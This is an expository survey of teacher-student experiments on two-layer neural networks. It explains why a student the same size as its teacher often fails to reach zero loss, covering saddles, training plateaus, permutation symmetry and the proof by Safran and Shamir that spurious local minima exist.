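# Teacher-student experiments on neural network training, and why a student the size of its teacher often fails to reach zero loss

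## The setup: teacher, student and zero loss

Researchers use teacher-student experiments to study how neural networks train. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to a set of targets. The targets usually come from real-world data, such as labels on photographs, but in a teacher-student experiment they come from a second network, called the teacher, whose weights the experimenter chooses and keeps fixed. The network being trained is called the student. Its training uses only the inputs and the teacher's outputs, not the teacher's weights.

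A student network with the same architecture as its teacher can reproduce the teacher's outputs exactly, because the teacher's weights are among those the student can learn. Training often settles at different weights, however, where the loss stops decreasing while still above zero.

### The networks and the loss

Most of the theory concerns networks with a single hidden layer. The input x is a list of d numbers. Hidden unit i has an input weight vector wᵢ, also of d numbers. The unit forms the weighted sum wᵢ·x, passes it through a fixed activation function σ, and multiplies the result by an output weight aᵢ. The student's output is the sum over its m hidden units:

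f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

The teacher's output g(x) has the same form, with r hidden units and input weight vectors v₁, …, vᵣ. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, max(0, z). Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, add a trainable constant (a bias) to every unit and to the output. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, fix every output weight at 1 and train only the input weight vectors.

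The loss measures how far the student is from the teacher:

L = ½ E[(f(x) − g(x))²]

Here E is the average over the input distribution, very often the standard Gaussian, in which each coordinate of x is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The average over all possible inputs is the population loss, which an average over a finite sample approximates. A wide enough student can fit a small sample perfectly and still differ from the teacher on other inputs, so experimenters use large samples or, where a formula exists, the exact average. Some authors omit the factor ½, which only doubles every reported loss.

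Four quantities describe the size of a problem: the input dimension d, the teacher width r, the student width m, and the width factor ρ = m/r. A same-size student has ρ = 1, and a student with ρ above 1 is overparameterized. The ratio r/d is the number of teacher hidden units per input dimension. Four teacher units give r/d = 2 in 2 input dimensions and 0.25 in 16. If the teacher is orthonormal, meaning its input weight vectors have length one and are mutually perpendicular, r cannot exceed d. The letters vary between papers. Safran and Shamir write k and n for r and m, while Sandbrink and colleagues write M, N and D for r, m and d.

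### What the arrangement buys

A network trained on photographs may stop at a high error because it is too small for the task, the labels are noisy, there is too little data, or training missed a good setting of the weights. A teacher-student experiment with m ≥ r rules out all but the last explanation, because a student with the teacher's weights, and an output weight of zero on any spare units, has zero loss.

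The smallest sufficient width is also known if the teacher has no redundant units. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) calls a network minimal if removing any unit makes zero loss unattainable. A network is not minimal if two units have the same input weight vector, because one unit with the sum of their output weights computes the same function. Nor is it minimal if a unit has output weight zero. ReLU allows other redundancies, such as two units whose input weight vectors point in the same direction but differ in length. With probability one, a teacher whose weights are drawn from a continuous distribution has none of these redundancies. An experimenter who draws such a teacher with r = 8 therefore knows that eight is the smallest number of units that can reach zero loss. For a real task, this number is rarely known.

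The experimenter also sets the difficulty by choosing r, d, ρ, the angles between the teacher's weight vectors and the signs of its output weights. Experimenters usually measure the success rate, which is the share of students that reach zero loss when many are trained on one teacher from different random starting weights. A computer never reaches exactly zero, so each study needs a threshold. Sandbrink and colleagues require a loss below 10⁻¹⁸. Safran and Shamir set aside every run that ended below 10⁻³ as probably close to an exact match. None of their runs ended between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so any threshold in that range would have set aside the same runs.

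### The difference from distillation

The terms "teacher" and "student" are also used in knowledge distillation, a practical technique in which a network, often a small one, trains on the outputs of a larger network or the combined outputs of several networks. The goal is a student that performs well, whether or not it copies the teacher exactly. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), an early and influential paper on the method, reports that the small model typically cannot match the teacher's output probabilities exactly, and that erring toward the correct answer helps.

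In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished "fidelity", how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, from "generalization", how well the student does on new data. When they distilled a ResNet-56 image classifier into a network of the same architecture, the student agreed with its teacher on far fewer than 99% of test images. With a small distillation dataset, the student was more accurate than the teacher, which was possible only because it did not copy all of the teacher's mistakes. Imperfect matching can therefore be useful in distillation, but it counts as a failure in the experiments that follow. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024), who aimed to recover a teacher's weights from its outputs in *Expand-and-Cluster*, consider any increase in the imitation loss unacceptable.

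The two literatures overlap on the role of optimization. Stanton and colleagues found low fidelity even when student and teacher had the same architecture, so they could rule out capacity as the main cause, and they name difficulties in optimization as a key reason. However, their teachers were trained on real images, and the choice of distillation data also affected the match. Using a synthetic teacher with unlimited inputs removes the influence of that choice.

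### Where training can stop

Think of the loss as the height of a landscape over the space of all student weights. The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes, one per weight, and gradient descent takes repeated small steps against it. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights θ follow

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Along such a path the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², so it falls as long as the gradient is not zero. The flow is stationary only at critical points, where ∇L = 0.

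The type of critical point depends on the curvature of the loss, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) give the standard test in *Escaping From Saddle Points*. If all eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum, and every small move raises the loss. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, and a small move along a direction of negative curvature lowers the loss. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the test is inconclusive. For example, x² + y⁴ and x² − y⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, but the first has a minimum there and the second has a saddle.

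A global minimum is a point with the lowest attainable loss, which is zero in this setup. Safran and Shamir formally define a spurious local minimum as a point whose loss is above the lowest attainable value but no greater than the loss at any point in some neighbourhood. Gradient flow that reaches a spurious minimum stays there. It stays at a saddle only if it arrives exactly along directions that lead into the saddle, and a slight disturbance sends it downhill again.

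A function of two numbers that Şimşek and colleagues use as an illustration shows both kinds of point:

log(1 + ½(w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + ½(w₁w₂ − 2)²)

The function is zero when w₁ and w₂ add up to 3 and multiply to 2, which happens at (1, 2) and (2, 1). On the diagonal, where w₁ = w₂, its lowest value is about 0.010, where both equal the cube root of 3, roughly 1.44. That point is a saddle, because the function rises in both directions along the diagonal but falls as w₁ and w₂ move apart. A gradient flow that starts on the diagonal cannot leave it, because the slopes in w₁ and w₂ are equal there. Şimşek and colleagues prove that, similarly, two hidden units in a network that start with identical weights stay identical under gradient flow. They also prove that units that start different do not become identical in finite time.

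### Reordering the units makes the loss non-convex

Convex functions are relatively easy to optimize. The value of a convex function halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points, so its global minima form a convex set and every critical point is a global minimum (Zhang, Qu and Wright, 2020, *From Symmetry to Geometry*). A symmetry makes a student network's loss nonconvex.

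The output f(x) is a sum over hidden units, so swapping the weights of two units does not change the function. A same-size student can therefore match a minimal teacher in r! ways, one for each assignment of student units to teacher units. That is 24 ways for r = 4 and about 3.6 million for r = 10. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, call these solutions partners and point out that there are r! of them only if all units are distinct. Under assumptions that exclude ReLU, Şimşek and colleagues show that the r! solutions are isolated points. With ReLU and trainable output weights there are more solutions, since doubling a unit's input weight vector and halving its output weight does not change the function.

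In models with this symmetry, the midpoint of two solutions is generally not a solution, as *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) notes, so the loss is not convex. The smallest ReLU example has two teacher units. Here their vectors v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular and have length one, all output weights equal 1, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The two zero-loss students are (v₁, v₂) and (v₂, v₁). At their midpoint, both student units have the vector u = ½(v₁ + v₂), which has length 1/√2 and makes a 45° angle with each teacher vector.

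Expanding the square in the loss leaves only averages of products of two ReLU units. In 2009 Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, found the integral that gives these averages in closed form. For vectors w and v at an angle θ,

p(w, v) = E[ReLU(w·x) ReLU(v·x)] = (1/2π) ‖w‖ ‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

Cho and Saul average over Gaussian weights with the inputs fixed, and their kernel has an extra factor of 2, but the integral is the same. To derive the formula, we only need the part of x in the plane of w and v. This part has a uniformly random direction φ and an average squared length of 2. For unit vectors, the average is therefore 1/π times the integral of cos φ cos(φ − θ) from θ − π/2 to π/2, the range of directions in which both factors are positive. That integral equals ½(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

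The formula gives every term of the loss:

- A teacher unit with itself has θ = 0 and p = 1/2. The two different teacher units have θ = π/2 and p = 1/(2π). Over all four ordered pairs the teacher terms add up to 1 + 1/π.
- Both student vectors equal u, and p(u, u) = ½ · ½ = 1/4. The four student terms add up to 1.
- A student unit with a teacher unit has θ = π/4, so p = (1/4π)(1 + 3π/4) = 1/(4π) + 3/16. The four mixed terms add up to 1/π + 3/4.

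The loss is half the student sum, minus the mixed sum, plus half the teacher sum:

L = ½ − (1/π + ¾) + ½(1 + 1/π) = ½(½ − 1/π) ≈ 0.091

A student that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of ½(1 + 1/π) ≈ 0.659, so the midpoint approximates the teacher fairly well but is not a solution.

At the midpoint, the student computes ReLU(v₁·x + v₂·x), while the teacher computes ReLU(v₁·x) + ReLU(v₂·x). These agree whenever v₁·x and v₂·x have the same sign. When the signs differ, which happens for half of all inputs, the student's output is too low by the smaller of the two absolute values. The average square of that shortfall on those inputs is 1 − 2/π, and ½ · ½ · (1 − 2/π) is again 0.091. With a linear activation, which has no bend at zero, the midpoint would have no error.

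The same example works for every orthonormal ReLU teacher with two or more units. Swapping two units of one solution gives another solution. At the midpoint between the two, the remaining units still cancel their teacher counterparts exactly, so the loss is 0.091 for any r.

### Why this does not yet explain failure

The non-convexity of the loss is not enough to explain why students get stuck. Two isolated solutions must have a barrier between them, but its lowest crossing can be a saddle, which gradient flow can leave. Zhang and colleagues survey non-convex problems, including the recovery of a signal from magnitudes alone, in which every local minimum is a symmetric copy of the true solution and all other critical points curve downward in directions that break the symmetry. Ge and colleagues prove that when every critical point other than a local minimum has a direction of downward curvature,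 gradient descent with a little added noise comes close to a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps. If all the local minima are global, it therefore comes close to a global minimum.

The two-unit ReLU problem belongs to this benign class. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, classified all its critical points for teacher vectors of length one with any angle up to 90° between them. Each critical point at which both student vectors are nonzero is either an exact match or a saddle with a strictly negative Hessian eigenvalue. The ReLU loss has no gradient at a zero vector, so they treated that case separately. They also proved that gradient flow reaches zero loss from all starting points except a set of volume zero.

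One of their saddles lies very close to the midpoint. When v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, both student vectors at this saddle lie on the line halfway between v₁ and v₂. Their length is 0.755, compared with 0.707 at the midpoint, and the loss is 0.089, compared with 0.091. Training from small weights slows down near this saddle but then escapes it. A same-size student therefore practically always reaches zero loss in this example, even though the same example proves that the loss is non-convex.

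Zhang and colleagues warn that not every symmetric problem is so well behaved, and counterexamples are easy to construct. Larger ReLU teachers are one example. Safran and Shamir proved that spurious minima exist for orthonormal teachers of 6 to 20 units, the largest size they checked. How often a student fails then depends on how many random starting points lead to those minima, which can't be worked out from the permutation argument.

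## From XOR to the training plateau, 1986 to 2000

Some of the earliest evidence on spare hidden units came from XOR, a task with only four data points. XOR ("exclusive or") takes two binary inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network without hidden units cannot compute XOR, but two hidden units are enough, so the researcher knows in advance that a solution exists, as in a teacher-student experiment.

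Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, used XOR to test backpropagation, the now standard method for computing a network's gradient. Yves Chauvin, a student in their laboratory, varied the number of hidden units. The network needed an average of about 245 presentations of the patterns to reach a small error with two hidden units, and about 120 with 32. Up to about 40 hidden units, the number of presentations P roughly followed P = 280 − 33 log₂ H, where H is the number of hidden units, so each doubling of H saved about 33 presentations.

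These numbers measure speed, not the success rate. In hundreds of XOR runs, Rumelhart and colleagues saw only two get stuck, both with two hidden units. Failures were more common when the task was adding two-bit binary numbers. About half of the runs failed with the minimum of two hidden units, but all succeeded with one extra unit. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) reported that they had met poor local minima only in networks with just enough connections for the task. Their explanation was that extra connections add dimensions to the weight space, which provide paths around the barriers, but they gave no proof.

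The two stuck XOR runs were probably not at local minima in the strict sense. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) report in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* that other researchers later proved XOR has no local minima at finite weights. From any finite weights, a path of strictly decreasing loss leads to the global minimum, and the supposed local minima lie at infinitely large weights. This fits the original observation that training a stuck network further only made its weights larger.

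### Why physicists adopted teachers

XOR is a single small task, but physicists wanted to know how large networks typically behave on random examples. Statistical mechanics derives the average properties of a system with very many parts without following each part. Applying it to learning requires knowing the distribution of the inputs and the rule that determines the labels, and a teacher network provides such a rule.

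Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated training as a noisy process that settles into a Gibbs distribution, where the probability of a weight setting with training error E is proportional to exp(−E/T) and the temperature T sets the amount of noise. They distinguished realizable rules, which a network of the given architecture can reproduce perfectly, from unrealizable ones. They found that for unrealizable rules the theory can predict many equally good minima separated by high barriers, as in the disordered magnets called spin glasses. If the teacher is no wider than the student, the rule is realizable by construction.

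A Gibbs distribution describes where noisy training ends up after a long time, but not how it gets there or how long that takes.

### Following the overlaps instead of the weights

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, described the path. Their networks are soft committee machines, in which every output weight is fixed at 1. The activation function is σ(z) = erf(z/√2), an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Training is online, meaning that each step uses one new random example x:

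wᵢ ← wᵢ + (η/d) δᵢ x, with δᵢ = σ′(wᵢ·x) (g(x) − f(x))

Here η is the learning rate. Saad and Solla did not track all the weights. They followed the dot products, or overlaps, between weight vectors:

- Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ, between two student units
- Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·vₙ, between a student unit and a teacher unit
- Tₙₚ = vₙ·vₚ, between two teacher units, which stays fixed

The overlaps are sufficient because both networks depend on x only through the weighted sums zᵢ = wᵢ·x and yₙ = vₙ·x. For Gaussian inputs, these sums are jointly Gaussian, with variances and covariances given by Q, R and T. The population loss therefore depends only on the overlaps.

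The same is true of the changes in the overlaps. Taking the dot product of the update with vₙ shows that Rᵢₙ changes by (η/d)δᵢyₙ. The change in Qᵢⱼ has a similar form, plus a second-order term with the factor ‖x‖², which is close to d when d is large. If t is the number of examples divided by d, the averages are

dRᵢₙ/dt = η E[δᵢyₙ]

dQᵢⱼ/dt = η E[δᵢzⱼ + δⱼzᵢ] + η² E[δᵢδⱼ]

These equations are closed, meaning that their right-hand sides depend only on Q, R and T. For a student and teacher with three units each, 15 changing numbers replace the student's 3d weights. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, note that the method becomes exact as d increases and covers students of any width. The η² term comes from training on one example at a time. When η is small, this term is negligible and the equations describe gradient flow on the population loss. Huang, Loureiro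 and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, use the ReLU version of these equations to classify local minima.

### The plateau and specialization

Saad and Solla solved the equations for three student units and an orthonormal teacher with three units. The loss first drops quickly and then stays almost constant for a long time. On this plateau, every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. For small η and any r = m, each student vector is close to

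w = (v₁ + … + vᵣ) / √(r(2r − 1))

All the students thus copy the same multiple of the teachers' average. The loss at this point is

L = (r/π) (π/6 − r arcsin(1/(2r)))

For r = 3, this loss is 0.0203. A student that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5, so the loss has already fallen by about 96% from that level while the students are still copies of one another.

The plateau ends when the student units specialize, meaning that each one's overlap with one teacher unit grows and its overlaps with the others shrink. Specialization does not affect the loss to first order, so the loss curve looks flat even after the student units have begun to separate. Once they have clearly separated, the loss falls to zero.

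The symmetric state is unstable, and small differences between the students grow exponentially. In units of ηt, they grow by a factor of e in a time

(π/(2r)) (2r − 1)^(1/2) (2r + 1)^(3/2)

This is about 22 for r = 3 and approaches 2πr for large r. The plateau lasts roughly this time multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which the initial differences must grow. Saad and Solla started with overlaps below 10⁻¹², so the differences had to grow by a factor of about e²⁸. Random starting vectors typically have overlaps of about 1/√d, which is as small as 10⁻¹² only when d is near 10²⁴. With d = 10,000, growth by a factor of about e⁵ is enough. Much of the length of the plateaus in their plots therefore comes from their choice of starting point.

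A higher learning rate shortens the plateau, but above about 5.4/r, to first order in 1/r, the students can no longer settle at zero loss. Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks*, derived the update that reduces the loss most per example. In their simulations, it led to far shorter plateaus than ordinary online backpropagation.

*Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning for Soft Committee Machines* (2021) reports that the plateau's length grows in proportion to the student's width, while its height does not change. The speed-up Chauvin found with extra width on XOR is therefore not a general rule, and a wider student may reach zero loss more often without getting there faster.

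### Critical points inherited from smaller networks

A student whose hidden units are all identical computes a function that a network with one hidden unit could also compute. Fukumizu and Amari studied this relation between smaller and larger networks in general, and proved that a critical point of a network gives rise to lines of critical points in a network with one more hidden unit.

Splitting one hidden unit of the smaller network into two copies produces such a line. If the unit has input weight vector u and output weight a, both copies keep the input weights u, and their output weights are λa and (1 − λ)a. The copies add up to the original unit, so the network's output is the same for every λ. The gradient also stays zero, because the derivative for each copy's output weight equals the original one, the derivatives for its input weights are the original ones multiplied by λ or 1 −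 λ, and all the original derivatives are zero.

Whether such a point is a minimum depends on what happens when the two copies move apart. For the squared loss, the relevant matrix is

A = a E[(f(x) − g(x)) σ″(u·x) x xᵀ]

where the average is over the training data and x includes a constant 1 if the units have biases. The curvature in the directions that separate the copies is proportional to λ(1 − λ)A. Suppose that the smaller network is at a local minimum with positive curvature in every direction:

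- If all eigenvalues of A are positive, the points with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles.
- If all are negative, the local minima are the points with λ below 0 or above 1.
- If A has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the whole line consists of saddles.

With a single input and no bias, A is a number, so unless it is zero, some part of the line consists of local minima. With more inputs, local minima require all of A's eigenvalues to have the same sign, which is a stronger requirement. Fukumizu and Amari concluded that the inherited points are saddles in many cases. The argument needs a smooth activation function such as tanh, so it does not apply directly to ReLU.

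Their first simulation amounts to a small teacher-student experiment. The target was 2σ(x) − σ(4x) plus a little noise, where σ is the logistic function, and the student had two hidden units. They found the best network with one hidden unit and split that unit into two equal copies. The loss was higher at all of one million random points near the resulting network than at the network itself. A student of the teacher's size can therefore have a spurious local minimum even with one input and two hidden units, at least when the teacher's output weights have opposite signs, as they do here.

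In the second simulation, the target came from three tanh units with two inputs. Fukumizu and Amari started a three-unit student near an inherited local minimum and trained it on one example at a time. The loss stayed nearly constant for about 50,000 passes through the data and then fell steeply. In their explanation, noise from single-example training moves the weights back and forth along the line of constant loss until they reach the part made up of saddles. Gradient flow has no such noise and would have stayed at the minimum. So the training method partly determines whether a local minimum traps a student permanently. An overview by Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) relates plateaus to singularities in the weight space, in networks of this kind and in Gaussian mixture models.

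### Two ReLU units in full

For two ReLU teacher units at an angle of at most 90°, Li and colleagues found only exact matches and saddles among the critical points with both student vectors nonzero. For these angles, that settled a conjecture that Tian made in 2017. Let b be the vector of length one halfway between v₁ and v₂, called the bisector. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, the saddles are as follows:

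- Both student vectors point along b, and their lengths add up to 1.511. The loss is 0.089.
- Both point in the opposite direction, −b, and their lengths add up to 0.097. The loss is 0.657, barely below the 0.659 of a student that outputs zero.
- One student vector is 1.511b and the other is −0.097b. The loss is 0.086.
- In three or more dimensions, the two vectors can also lean away from b in opposite directions, both perpendicular to the teachers' plane.

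The saddles with both vectors along b form a line like those of Fukumizu and Amari, because they consist of the best single ReLU unit split into two. To find its length, note that two student vectors along b with combined length s compute s·ReLU(b·x). The closed formula for averages of two ReLU units gives

L(s) = s²/4 − cs + ½(1 + 1/π), with c = (¾ + 1/π)/√2 ≈ 0.755

The loss is lowest at s = 2c = √2(¾ + 1/π) ≈ 1.511, where it equals ½(1 + 1/π) − c² ≈ 0.089. If the two students share this length equally, they are at the saddle close to the midpoint of the two solutions.

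Training from small weights leads to this saddle because the bisector b is much easier to detect than the difference between v₁ and v₂. The teacher's output tends to increase with b·x, so the gradient turns the student toward b even when its weights are small. Swapping v₁ and v₂ reverses the splitting direction, v₁ − v₂, but leaves the output unchanged, so the output has no linear correlation with the input along that direction. The lowest-order correlation is quadratic, which gives a weaker signal.

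Small student vectors therefore turn toward b before their lengths change much, and then they grow. Once both vectors lie along b, the sum s of their lengths follows ds/dt = 1.511 − s, while the difference between their lengths stays constant. If the weights start small and similar in size, the student therefore comes close to the saddle where the two lengths are equal.

At that saddle, the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue is in the direction that moves one student toward v₁ and the other toward v₂. For perpendicular teachers, this eigenvalue is −μ, with μ = 2/(1 + 3π/4) ≈ 0.596. A small separation grows like e^(μt), doubling about every 1.2 units of time. Moving the students apart in a direction outside the teachers' plane also lowers the loss, but the curvature is half as large.

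The escape time depends on how far apart the students are at the start. If each starting weight is an independent normal variable with a small standard deviation s₀, the separation along the splitting direction is about s₀, while the length of a student vector is about s₀√d. Under further conditions on the start, which hold with constant probability, Li and colleagues proved that the escape time is

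(1/μ − 1) log(1/s₀) + ½ log d

plus a bounded error. For perpendicular teachers, starting weights ten times smaller add about 1.6 units of time, and an input dimension 100 times larger adds about 2.3. In simulations with random starts, the escape time grew with log d at fitted slopes of 0.48 and 0.55, close to the predicted ½. The time from escape to the solution hardly depended on d.

Part of this account carries over to larger teachers. Li and colleagues proved that for any number of teacher vectors with equal angles of at most 90° between them, the initial signal is strongest in the direction of their average. They did not prove that larger students always leave the resulting plateau. Two units were already a special case in the earlier theory. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998) finds that as the number of training examples grows, two S-shaped units specialize gradually,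 but three or more do so in a sudden jump. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) finds that ReLU units specialize gradually, so the type of transition depends on the activation function as well as the width.

### Telling a slow saddle from a trap

An experimenter who stopped the perpendicular two-unit run on its plateau would record a final loss of 0.089 and count the run as a failure, although the student would almost certainly have reached zero loss with more time. A loss curve can be flat because the student is moving slowly past a saddle or because it is trapped, and the experimenter can't tell which from the value of the loss.

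The simplest way to check whether a student is stuck or just slow is to train it longer, but it is hard to know how long to wait, because that depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the input dimension. The Hessian gives more direct evidence. If it has a clearly negative eigenvalue, as it does at the two-unit saddle, the student can still descend. If no eigenvalue is negative, the test can be inconclusive, because the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue everywhere on a line of inherited critical points. A success rate measured after a fixed number of steps can therefore count slow students as stuck unless the experimenter checks where the failed runs ended.

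## Whether bad local minima exist, 2014 to 2018

In the mid-2010s, several research groups hoped to prove that a same-size ReLU student with Gaussian inputs has no spurious local minima. This would mean that gradient descent could be slow but could not get trapped. *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely held explanation for why gradient methods train deep networks so well, which is that the loss has no local minima or that any that exist are close in value to the global minimum.

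### Why many expected none

Part of the optimism came from matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table, such as users' ratings of films. The usual loss is not convex, and early theory required a starting point close to the solution, but random starts worked well in practice. Ge, Lee and Ma (2016) proved in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* that for symmetric tables of this kind, with enough visible entries and a penalty on very large rows, every local minimum is global. Gradient descent from a random start then succeeds with probability one.

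The simplest case needs only a few lines. Suppose all entries are visible and the table is zzᵀ, where z is a vector of length one. We look for a vector x that minimizes ½‖zzᵀ − xxᵀ‖², which is zero at x = z and x = −z. The gradient vanishes where

(z·x) z = ‖x‖² x

If z·x is not zero, x must be a multiple of z, and only z and −z satisfy the equation. If z·x is zero, then x = 0, where the loss curves downward along z. The symmetry between z and −z therefore creates a saddle point but no bad local minimum. Researchers had similar results for phase retrieval, dictionary learning and some tensor problems, which gave reason to hope that the r! equivalent solutions of a student network would not create bad local minima either.

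There were also partial guarantees for ReLU students. Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, derived the gradient of the population loss in closed form. For one student unit w and one teacher unit v at an angle θ, gradient flow follows

dw/dt = −½w + (1/2π) [(π − θ) v + ‖v‖ sin θ · w/‖w‖]

Tian proved that if w starts closer to v than the origin is, its distance to v keeps shrinking. Almost half of all starting points near the origin meet this condition, so a small random start succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε)/2, where ε shrinks with the size of the starting weights. The actual probability is higher, because the only term in the formula that does not lie along w points toward v. The student therefore turns toward the teacher from every start except one in exactly the opposite direction, and a single unit reaches zero loss from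 almost anywhere.

For several units, Tian's guarantee requires an orthonormal teacher and a start in which each student vector has a component x along its own teacher vector and a component y along each of the others. The student reaches zero loss if x is even slightly larger than y. If the two are equal, it ends at a saddle, which for r = 2 is the one with two student vectors of length 0.755. Choosing a start with x larger than y requires knowing the teacher. Tian conjectured that the student also converges from noisy versions of this start, and his simulations supported this unless the noise was large. When the teacher's output weights had mixed signs, the simulated students failed even with the correct output weights.

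Zhong and colleagues covered a wider range of teachers but a smaller region of the weight space. They assumed that the teacher's input weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires r ≤ d, and that its output weights are known. Under these assumptions, all eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive near the solution, for ReLU and several smooth activations. They proved this only within a region that shrinks as r grows. According to Safran and Shamir, each guarantee for their own setting was similarly limited to a single unit, to training that starts near the solution, or to part of the weight space.

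### Early signs of trouble

Experiments had already given reason to suspect that bad local minima exist. In *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) used a random ReLU teacher with 150 input dimensions and 60 hidden units to train students 1, 2, 4 and 8 times as wide as the teacher. The wider students converged much faster than the same-size student, but slow convergence doesn't prove that a student is stuck in a bad local minimum.

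In *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes* (2014), Sagun, Güney and colleagues used a larger teacher, with two hidden layers of 500 and 300 units. They trained it on half of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 211 of 10,000 test images. They labeled the other half with the teacher's output probabilities and trained students of four sizes on it. The average training loss was 0.0183 for students with 50 units in each hidden layer, 0.0170 for students of the teacher's size, and 0.0168 for students with 1,200 units in each hidden layer. Even the students at least as large as the teacher did not reach zero loss. Sagun and colleagues concluded that training had either stopped at a critical point or slowed down drastically in a very flat region.

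This result is weaker evidence than it seems. Sagun and colleagues trained the teacher with cross-entropy, the usual cost for classifiers, and they do not name a different cost for the students. If the target probabilities are pⱼ and the student's are qⱼ, the cross-entropy is −Σ pⱼ log qⱼ. It is lowest when q = p, and that minimum is zero only if the teacher is completely certain. For a label of 90% and 10%, a perfect copy of the teacher still has a cost of 0.33. If the students used this cost, some or all of the remaining 0.017 may come from the teacher's uncertainty, which would also explain why students of such different sizes ended at nearly the same value.

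Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, avoided this ambiguity by using the squared loss and noise-free targets. They also drew fresh samples at every step, so a shortage of data could not explain any remaining error. Their ReLU students, which were the same size as the teacher, still did not reach zero error under various learning-rate schedules, and they report the same result even with an orthogonal teacher. They took this as a sign of spurious local minima. However, a long plateau near a saddle can produce the same error curve, so settling the question required a proof.

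### How Safran and Shamir proved that traps exist

Safran and Shamir proved that a spurious minimum exists by showing that a true local minimum must lie very close to a point that gradient descent had found. They did not solve ∇L = 0 directly because, although the gradient has a closed form, they knew of no formula for its zeros. They also needed a proof that went beyond the numerical result, because gradient descent finds points where the gradient is tiny, but practically never one where it is exactly zero.

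They first trained the student with ordinary gradient descent, using the coordinate axes of an r-dimensional space as the teacher vectors and fixing all output weights at 1. Training ran until the gradient for each student unit had a norm of at most 10⁻⁹. If the loss was still clearly positive, they treated the final weights θ as a candidate for a bad local minimum.

Three numbers describe the loss around the candidate. Let ε be an upper bound on the norm of the gradient, λ the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and B an upper bound on the third derivative in any direction nearby. By Taylor's theorem, a step of length t in any direction u gives

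L(θ + tu) ≥ L(θ) − εt + ½λt² − ⅙Bt³

For extremely short steps, the term −εt dominates and the loss might fall slightly. For long steps, the bound is useless because of the cubic term. If ε is small enough compared with λ²/B, there is a range in between where the quadratic term wins and the loss must be higher than at the candidate. This holds at the distance

t₀ = (3λ − √(9λ² − 25Bε)) / (2B)

which is about 2ε/λ when ε is very small.

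The loss is continuous, so it has a lowest point in the ball of radius t₀ around the candidate. That point cannot be on the surface, where the loss is everywhere higher than at the center, so it lies inside and is a local minimum. The candidate itself need not be a critical point.

The last step of the proof bounds how fast the loss can change inside the ball. The ball is so small that a loss of about 0.02 cannot drop to zero within it at this rate, so this minimum is not an exact match. For r = 6, the ball has a radius of 1.12 × 10⁻⁷, and the minimum inside it has a loss of at least 0.02508.

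The argument depends on inequalities between computed numbers, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds, so Safran and Shamir checked the inequalities with symbolic arithmetic, which guarantees as many digits as needed. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue was the hardest to check. They computed the eigenvalues in ordinary arithmetic, then bounded the error from rounding the matrix entries, from the mismatch between the matrix and its computed decomposition, and from the computed eigenvectors not being exactly perpendicular. By Weyl's inequality, changing a symmetric matrix shifts its eigenvalues by no more than the size of the change. If the smallest computed eigenvalue is still positive after subtracting the total error, the true one is therefore positive too.

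Bounding the third derivative also required care, because the ReLU loss is not smooth where a student vector is zero or two student vectors coincide. Safran and Shamir bounded the derivative in a somewhat larger ball, confirmed that t₀ was smaller than that ball's radius, and checked that the final ball contained no nonsmooth points. Verifying one candidate took anywhere from under a minute to a few hours.

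### What the theorem covers

The theorem states that, for an orthonormal teacher with d = r, the population loss has spurious local minima in these cases:

- same-size students with r = m = 6, 7, …, 20
- students with one extra unit, for r = 8 and for every r from 10 to 19

Safran and Shamir then extended the result to any input dimension above r. Padding every weight vector with zeros leaves the norm of the gradient unchanged. The Hessian keeps its old eigenvalues and gains those of one small matrix, repeated for each new dimension. If the new eigenvalues are positive for one extra dimension, they are positive for any number of extra dimensions.

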